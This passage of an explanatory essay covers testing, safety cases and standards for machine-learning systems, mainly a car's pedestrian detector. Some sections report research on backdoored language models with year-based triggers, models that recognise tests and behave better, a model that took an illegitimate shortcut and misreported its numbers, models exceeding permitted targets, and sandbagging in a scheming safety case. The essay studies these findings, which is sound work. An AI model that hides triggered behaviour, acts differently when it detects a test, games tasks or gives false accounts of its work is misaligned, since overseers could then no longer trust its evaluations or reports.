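Real weaknesses usually have a pattern. Images taken under flickering lamps resemble one another, and the network's confidence probably falls gradually as the flicker gets stronger, so a search that varied the lighting could find the failures by following the drop in confidence. A search would find no such drop in the unsafe network from the proof, which matches the safe one exactly except on the inputs where it fails. Srivastava acknowledges that the results concern worst-case networks and don't imply that typical trained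 networks contain hidden conditions like this.

The result also matters much less once somebody knows the condition and can sample it. One staged test under the lamps reveals the failure if the network misses every pedestrian there, and 299 tests without a miss bound the miss rate there at 1%, which would add at most 10⁻³ to the overall rate. Finding out that the lamps matter is harder, and a carmaker is more likely to learn that from recent road recordings than from more tests drawn from an old profile.

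### Behaviour that somebody planted

The network's weakness under the lamps arose by accident, but someone who trains a network could also deliberately make it behave differently under a hidden condition. As Srivastava notes, Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some planted behaviour can't be detected from outside. A carmaker that buys its camera unit therefore can't rule out planted behaviour with any amount of testing. It has to rely partly on knowing who trained the network, on what data, and who could have changed it since.

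Planted behaviour can also survive attempts to train it away. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a language model, a network that generates text. The researchers trained the model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when its input gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour often taught the model to hide the planted behaviour better.

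A likely explanation, from Barez and colleagues, is that the model already behaves safely without the trigger, so safety training has almost nothing to correct and leaves the mechanism in place. A tester whose inputs all gave the year as 2023 would also have seen only safe behaviour, because ε would have been zero. Anyone who thought of changing the year could easily have found this trigger, but the behaviour in the cryptographic proofs is not so easy to find.

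### Models that recognise a test

A pedestrian detector receives an image with no information about its purpose, so it may respond differently to simulated and real images, but only because the pixels differ. General-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, receive long written instructions and can often detect from them that they are being tested. If such a model behaves better when it detects a test, then ordinary use is a condition that is absent from the tests. In the extreme case, ε is 0 and δ is 1, and Srivastava's minimum error is L ÷ 4 for any number of tests.

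Developers now measure how often a model's choices are affected by treating a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's system card, a report on testing and safety, for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier Claude models.

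A tester with access only to the outputs could not have produced these figures. The figures also don't establish the most important quantity, which is how far, and in which direction, recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this. The measured failure rate is too low if the model becomes more careful in a test, and could be too high if it treats the test as a game in which nothing matters.

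*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that gave a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it).

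peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task. Even so, a tester who announced the test would have measured about a fifth of the unannounced rate. The 34% may also be too low, since the model could have recognised some of the unannounced runs as tests. Judging the outputs was difficult too. Some runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating first looked like the grader's mistakes, because the model's account of its solution was false. It had reported numbers that differed from those in its code.

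A result of zero failures needs the same caution. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible tasks and tested whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in normal service, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. If there had been 300 independent cases, the zero-failure rule would put an upper limit of 1% on Astra's failure rate, but only for situations like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way outside tests.

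Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note acknowledging that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The note advised reading the results alongside the company's findings on test recognition. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a finding from the next version's system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

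### One in a billion, applied to behavioural tests

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had done poorly on tests of these abilities. Barrett and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the safety case and reported on their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

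In one of their objections, Barrett and colleagues apply the 1993 argument about flight software to AI. Black-box testing alone can't demonstrate a failure probability of around 10⁻⁹ even for conventional software, and they conclude that the same limit applies to opaque AI systems.

For a general-purpose model, it is not obvious what unit the 10⁻⁹ failure rate should use. Aviation regulators use flight hours. If a tester used requests, a model that answers a billion requests a day would still fail about once a day at that rate. The tester would also need an operational profile to draw the requests from. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

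The objection is weaker than it first appears, because DeepMind claimed an inability, not a low failure rate. A few runs at full throttle are enough to show that a car can't reach 500 km/h. This works because engineers know how a car's top speed depends on its engine, and because the car is running at its limit. Neither is true of a language model. A model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, so its score sets only a lower limit on its ability. The tests recorded actions, so they could not distinguish a model that was unaware of its situation from one that was aware but did not act on it.

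The tests also covered less than their number suggested. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so Barrett and colleagues count the 11 as about three distinct tests. Most tests ran in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up as a model stores notes from one session to the next. The reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that the model did not reliably show the behaviours tested, and weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. These specific gaps weaken the safety case more than the 10⁻⁹ figure does, and better tests could close some of them.

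### What access to internals adds

Barez and colleagues explain that two networks can produce the same outputs in very different ways. One pedestrian detector might respond to the shape of a body, and another to the contrast between dark legs and an evenly lit road. Both could pass every test until flickering lamps were installed. Someone who examined the networks' internal workings might notice the difference before then.

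For the example car, the supplier's training data might be the most useful thing to have access to. If the supplier sorted its night-time images by type of lamp and found none with flicker, the tester would know to stage a test with flickering lamps next. Sorting images is much easier than interpreting millions of weights. Access to activations does not guarantee useful evidence, since neuron coverage is only weakly linked to faults.

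In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that independent auditors of the leading AI companies need this kind of access. Most outside assessments now rely on public information and products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether the company left out bad results. The auditors would see model internals, training processes and governance records, and could interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. A carmaker could propose similar terms to its camera supplier.

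Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and at the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Companies also change their models and the surrounding software so often that an audit's correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

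### How accurate a probe has to be

A probe, a common tool for reading a network's internals, is a simple classifier that predicts from the network's activations whether some condition is present. In a follow-up to the experiment with the planted security holes, MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes that predicted whether the trigger was active. Given one input with the trigger and one without, such a probe would pick out the one with the trigger more than 99 times in 100. However, the researchers knew that the model had a planted behaviour to look for, and detecting the behaviour does not remove it.

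Rare conditions are harder to find with a probe. Suppose about ten in a million test images show a flickering lamp, and a probe flags 99% of those images and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 images without a flickering lamp. A person would have to look through roughly 1,000 flagged images to find one real case.

Probes are more useful for measuring how common a condition has become on the road, because nobody has to label the images. Srivastava shows how to correct the count for the probe's errors. If the probe flags a share q of the images, the condition's true share is

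p = (q − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the probe detects 90% of the lamp images, raises a false alarm on 5% of the others, and flags 13.5% of the images from the road. The estimated share of lamp images on the road is (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 10%. If the false alarm rate on road images is actually 10%, the true share is 0.035 ÷ 0.80, or 4.4%. The tester therefore needs to know how accurate the probe is on road images, which may differ from the images used to build it.

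Srivastava also calculates how many samples are enough to estimate the failure rate in real use this way. With a perfect probe, about 39,000 samples from real use and as many from testing are enough for an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence. If the detection rate is 75% and the false alarm rate 25%, about 158,000 of each are enough.

These figures are too low for a rare condition. The proof treats the failure rate under the condition as an average over all the test samples, but only samples that meet the condition provide evidence about it. If lamps appear in one test in 100,000, a set of 39,000 tests has about a two in three chance of containing none. The method also assumes that the tester has samples from real use, and the lamps were missed because such samples were scarce.

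A probe can detect information in a network's activations, but it can't establish that the network uses that information. The type of street lamp may be readable from the activations even if it has no effect on whether the network reports a pedestrian. To check, a researcher has to change the activations and observe whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have largely not tested the assumption that understanding a model's internals makes it safer.

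### Proofs and the properties they cover

Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that a network has some property for every input in a stated range. The proof covers rare conditions in that range that 10,000 random tests could miss. But it requires access to the network's weights and a precise statement of the property.

Engineers can state precisely what a network must do when its inputs are a few meaningful numbers. For a network that advises pilots on avoiding other aircraft, they can write that it must not advise a turn when the other aircraft is far away and moving further off. For a network that draws boxes around pedestrians in camera images, they can write that no change of up to 2% in the brightness of any pixel may remove the box around the pedestrian in a particular image. They can't write that the network must detect every pedestrian, because that would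 take a formula that identifies which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian, and such a formula could replace the network.

A proof about small changes in brightness covers one pedestrian in one coat with a little camera noise. It would extend to flickering lamps only if someone had already thought of flicker and described its effect on the pixels.

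## Turning test results into a release decision

Neither tests nor proofs can rule out every unforeseen condition, but the makers of the example car still have to decide whether to sell it. Safety engineers usually justify such a decision with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A reviewer should be able to trace each claim to its evidence and see every assumption.

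Kläs and colleagues divide the argument into two branches. The target branch is meant to show that the failure rate is below a stated limit. The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") branch is meant to show that the makers have avoided and removed faults as far as they sensibly could. The ALARP branch matters most when the limit is lenient. A warning device that often fails to warn may still be better than none, so its limit could be lenient enough for the makers to meet while leaving faults that would be easy to fix.

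Random tests belong in the target branch because they estimate how often the function fails. Search results and coverage reports mostly belong in the ALARP branch, as evidence that the developers searched widely for faults and repaired those they found. Dong and colleagues make a similar distinction between assessment testing, which estimates reliability, and debug testing, which looks for failures.

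### Two claims about the same car

Suppose the makers of the example car run 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. They could write:

> The pedestrian detector is 99.9% reliable. It passed all 5,000 tests, which covered every pair of operating conditions.

Or they could write:

> Version 7 of the braking function fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, with 95% confidence, on paved roads in Germany at up to 60 km/h and in the light and weather listed in our operational profile. A demand occurs when a pedestrian is on a collision course and the driver has not reacted. A failure is a demand on which the car hits the pedestrian although it would have stopped in time with a perfect detector. We drew 5,000 independent demands at random from the profile and simulated them, and the function failed on none. We assume that the profile matches real use, that at most one demand in 5,000 falls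 outside it, that the simulator's images are no easier than a real camera's, and that the test demands were not used in developing version 7.

The first claim is indefensible because it is ambiguous. The 99.9% could be a percentage of images, pedestrians or demands. The 5,000 tests could be successive images from a few dozen approaches, or demands that the developers had already used to fix the network. The coverage figure is not evidence of reliability.

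The second claim can be checked, starting with the arithmetic. A clean run of 2,995 demands would be enough if the test oracle never overlooked a failure and nobody ever used the car outside the profile. To allow for oracle errors, the makers show the oracle 72 known failures. It flags them all, so with 97.5% confidence it overlooks at most 5%. At the same confidence level, 5,000 clean demands bound the visible failure rate at 0.00074. The makers then count every demand outside the profile as a failure:

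0.00074 ÷ 0.95 + 0.0002 ≈ 0.00098

Both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence, so the result is just inside the limit of 0.001. The 0.0002 is partly a judgement. Kläs and colleagues note that statistics alone can rarely provide this figure, so the experts who estimate it should be pessimistic.

A reviewer who finds that one demand in 1,000 falls outside the profile can see that the claim fails, because those demands alone would account for the entire allowed failure rate. The weakest assumption is the one about the simulator, which the calculation doesn't quantify. The makers can test it by staging 100 of the simulated demands on a track with a dummy. A hundred passes would bound the failure rate only at about 3%, but the makers could also compare the distance at which the network first detects the pedestrian in each simulated demand and its staged copy. If detection is consistently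 later on the track, the simulator is too easy and the 5,000 passes provide much weaker evidence.

### What the standards ask of testing

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is a general standard for vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction. Carmakers following it set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and validate the function against them, but the standard does not fix one acceptable failure rate for every function.

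ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, data quality, architecture, verification and validation, and the evidence for a safety argument. It focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, so the makers of a pedestrian detector have to work those details out themselves. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard, and ISO has listed it as due for revision since 10 February 2026.

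UL 4600, an American standard, covers products that operate without human supervision, so it would apply to the driverless version of the example car. Its third edition, from March 2023, added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard prescribes the topics a safety case must address, but makers still have to find the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

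*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides more of the argument itself. This University of York method combines reusable patterns for a safety case with a process for producing the evidence. Its developers published a journal article about it in 2025, and that year Britain's Military Aviation Authority pointed applicants to it in a regulatory notice that also lists European civil guidance (MAA, 2025). Developers following AMLAS are expected to show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and to justify any gaps. Kläs and colleagues object that neither AMLAS nor the other proposals they reviewed include a way to calculate how such gaps affect the measured failure rate. They try to do this with their own additions for wrong labels and out-of-domain use.

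The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed requests about testing. In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA asks applicants to:

- measure performance on a test set and feed the result into the safety assessment
- check that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not upset the output
- test adverse conditions such as snow and fog, and inputs from outside the intended conditions
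- show that the test set covers the whole operational design domain
- evaluate performance across all pairs of the domain's parameters.

In the example, 12 demands could satisfy the request for pairs, but 12 passes would bound the failure rate only at 22%, so the failure rate in the safety assessment has to determine the size of the test set. Covering the whole domain, by contrast, is difficult when a system has many parameters, as Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*. Werner (2026) observes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for reaching them.

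EASA requires an applicant who buys a finished model to collect and label their own test data. The applicant may rely on the supplier's documentation for several objectives about how the model was trained. If that documentation is insufficient, the applicant must meet those objectives themselves, which they can't do through black-box testing. A camera supplier that refuses to document its training could therefore block an approval even if its network passed every test.

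None of the aviation rules is final. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation regulators that it had proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026. The new issue also covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was working on applying its framework to individual aviation domains. Industry is writing a standard, ED-324, for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI. EUROCAE (2026), the European body that publishes it, still listed ED-324 as under development in June, with a target date of 31 December 2026 set by its working group.

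### Adding a second channel

Carmakers who can't show that a network's failure rate is very low can design the car so that the network doesn't need to be that reliable. Dong and colleagues divide a system's target failure rate among its components using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a hazard. If any one of several rare failures can cause the hazard, their probabilities roughly add. If all of them must happen together, their probabilities multiply, as long as the failures are independent.

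Suppose the example car gets a radar channel, and the camera and the radar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If either channel can apply the brakes alone, the car hits a pedestrian only when both miss, which happens in one demand in 10,000 if the misses are independent. But either channel can now cause ghost braking. If the car brakes only when both channels agree, as SMIRK does, ghost braking becomes much rarer, but the car hits a pedestrian whenever either channel misses, which happens in about 2% of demands.

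The multiplication breaks down when some demands are hard for both channels. In the operational profile, 5% of pedestrians step out from behind an object, often a parked van. A van can hide part of a person from the camera and clutter the radar signal. Let each channel miss 15% of these pedestrians and 0.26% of the others, which still makes about 1% overall. Even if the channels err independently within each group, the probability that both miss is

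0.05 × 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.0026² ≈ 0.0011

This is 11 times the product of the two overall rates. A tester who wants to use the product has to run both channels on the same demands and count joint misses. Showing a joint rate below 10⁻⁴ this way takes about 30,000 demands without a joint miss, as many as a single channel would need for the same target.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…*, proved that engineers can multiply under a weaker condition if one channel is simple enough to contain no faults at all. Let channel A be complex, with a probability pA of failing on a random demand. Let channel B be simple, with a probability pB of containing any fault that could make it fail. The argument has four steps:

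1. The system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it contains a fault, so the system's failure probability is at most the probability that A fails and B contains a fault.
3. B either contained a fault or didn't before the demand arose, and A is no more likely to fail on a random demand in one case than in the other.
4. The system's failure probability is therefore at most pA × pB.

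If the network fails once in 1,000 demands and engineers put a 1% probability on the simple channel being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. This holds even if a faulty simple channel would fail on exactly the demands that the network fails on. Makers could support the 10⁻³ figure with 2,995 failure-free demands, whereas demonstrating 10⁻⁵ directly would take about 300,000.

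The theorem treats pA and pB as known, but an assessor might have been too optimistic about both channels for the same reason, such as an error in their shared requirements. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for such an error and assume that the system then always fails, which gives a bound of about C + pA × pB. If C is one in 10,000, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and almost all of it comes from C.

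The 1% also needs supporting evidence, which could come from the record of similar systems, as Zhao and colleagues suggest for a CBI prior. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such systems have faults would take 299 systems without a fault, which few organisations could produce.

Formal verification is a more direct source of confidence. Unlike a pedestrian detector, a conventional program of a few hundred lines can have a precise specification, such as "apply full braking whenever the radar reports an object less than two seconds away". Proving that code meets its specification used to take a great deal of work. Verifying the small operating system kernel seL4, for example, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write many machine-checkable proofs, which reduces that work. A braking monitor would need a proof of its full behaviour, not just of the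 absence of memory errors, but it is much smaller than a kernel.

Even a complete proof covers only the program. If the radar receives no echo from a child standing beside a metal barrier, a perfect program will not brake. Suppose the radar gives no usable echo in 1% of demands. The probability that this happens and the camera also misses the pedestrian is between zero and 10⁻³ per demand, depending on how often the two sensors miss the same people. The makers must measure this probability and add it to the 10⁻⁵, which may well be the smaller of the two.

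### Retesting after a change

For the driver-assisted car, the simplest policy is to test each release on 5,000 newly drawn demands, which takes three and a half days at a minute per demand. It is also worth rerunning the old failures and borderline images, since they quickly show whether a repair no longer works, but they can't replace the new draw.

EASA's concept paper lists which earlier work still counts after four kinds of change. If applicants move the same network to a new chip, they keep the evidence about data and training but repeat every step of the implementation, including all tests. If they change the training software, they also repeat the checks on the learning process. To get approval for a new place, such as another airport, they review the limits of the operational design domain and collect and label new data. If they add a new function, such as detecting drones as well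 as aircraft, they revisit almost all the earlier work. After each of these changes, EASA expects applicants to measure performance on a test set again.

On the road, where tests cost far more, makers will want to reuse the old version's record. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) allows this if the assessor can state a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version passed m demands, the new one has passed n, and neither has failed. The assessor had a prior confidence θ that the old version's failure rate was at most ε, and the new version must stay below p. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior contains three possibilities, with these weights after the tests:

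- Both versions are good: (θ + φ − 1) × (1 − ε)^(m+n)
- Both are just over the limit: (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^(m+n)
- The old one was practically faultless and the new one is just over the limit: about (1 − φ) × (1 − p)ⁿ

The assessor's confidence in the new version is the first weight divided by the sum of all three. The formula requires θ + φ to exceed 1. The table shows the result for a limit of 10⁻³, with 90% prior confidence that the old version's rate was at most 10⁻⁴.

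| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New clean demands needed, after 3,000 on the old version | After 10,000 on the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 560 | 1,230 |
| 90% | 1,350 | 2,070 |
| 80% | 2,240 | 2,990 |

A longer clean record for the old version increases the number of tests the new one needs. Ten thousand passes are more likely from a practically faultless old version than from one that fails once in 10,000 demands, so they make it more likely that the old version was excellent and the new one is worse. Zhao and colleagues describe such a record as "too good to be true". With only 80% confidence and 10,000 old passes, the old record does not reduce the number of tests below the 2,995 demands of a fresh classical test.

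A high φ for a retrained network is justified only if there is evidence for it, such as a comparison of both versions on the same demands. The 5,000 simulated demands are easy enough to run that the makers can do without φ.

Regulators can also agree in advance on how a maker will handle changes. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices that use AI, which describe the intended modifications and how the maker will test them. A carmaker could likewise commit to the number of tests and the pass marks before the next version exists, which would remove the temptation to adjust them afterwards.

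### What to watch after release

Suppose the makers sell 100,000 cars, which together face 4,000 demands a year. At the limit of 10⁻³ failures per demand, the function would fail about four times a year. If the makers investigate the whole function once they count nine failures in a year, chance alone would cause a false alarm in about one year in 50. But if the true rate doubled to eight failures a year, they would have only a 41% chance of counting nine within the year. With a million cars and a threshold of 52 failures, they would almost certainly detect a doubling, but only after dozens of collisions.

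Collision counts are therefore a last resort. Earlier warnings come from checking the assumptions in the release claim, one by one.

| What the makers track | Assumption it tests | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each light, weather and clothing condition in the logs | The profile matches real use | Recalculate the bound with the new shares, and retest any condition that has become much more common |
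| Share of demands outside the profile | At most one in 5,000 | Above that, withdraw the claim until new tests cover the added conditions, or restrict where the function operates |
| Cases where the driver or radar reacted and the camera network didn't | The simulator is no easier than the road | Review a sample by hand, and search in simulation around any new kind of miss |
| Collisions with pedestrians | The failure rate itself | Investigate every one, and the whole function if the count passes the trigger |

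Kläs and colleagues treat the share of uses outside the intended conditions as growing over time, so a release claim holds only for a limited period. If the example car's share starts at 0.0002 and rises by 0.0001 a year, the claim supported by 5,000 demands expires within three months, because the bound was only just below the limit. Another 5,000 failure-free demands before release would extend that to about four years.

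Makers can collect much of this evidence in shadow mode, in which the network runs in ordinary cars and records its outputs without controlling anything. Drivers avoid most pedestrians themselves, so shadow mode yields far more encounters than there are true demands. The mix of encounters differs from the mix of true demands, so makers have to weight the results before comparing them with the limit.

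Herd and colleagues count successes and failures separately for each situation, such as fog at dusk, instead of keeping one count for the whole function. If the car's weather classifier gives an 80% probability of fog and 20% of clear weather, a miss adds 0.8 to the failure count for fog and 0.2 to the one for clear weather. A rise in misses in fog is then visible even when most of the data comes from clear days. Developers can also see which situations have little evidence and test those next.

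The makers should decide before release who can switch the function off, and on what evidence. Once a fleet is on the road, any pause costs money, and a company can always blame the first death on bad luck. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive after one death to restore the earlier confidence in its safety. If the fleet already had a very long record without a death, and the makers kept their prior belief that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, it would need about nine billion more miles without another death.

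### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Commonest misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The tests included every listed condition, or every listed combination | Reporting the percentage as if it were a success rate |
| Search results | The function fails in these particular scenarios | Reading the share of failed runs as a failure rate, or an empty search as proof of a low one |
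| Random tests | The failure rate of this version is below the bound, at the stated confidence, for this operational profile | Counting related images as independent tests, or rerunning the same tests after fixing the failures |
| Weighted simulation | The failure rate is near the estimate, if the sampling reached every important kind of failure | Quoting the small standard error as if it also covered failures that nobody suspected |
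| Field data | These versions had this failure rate in the places where they operated | Carrying the figure over to a new version or region without fresh tests |
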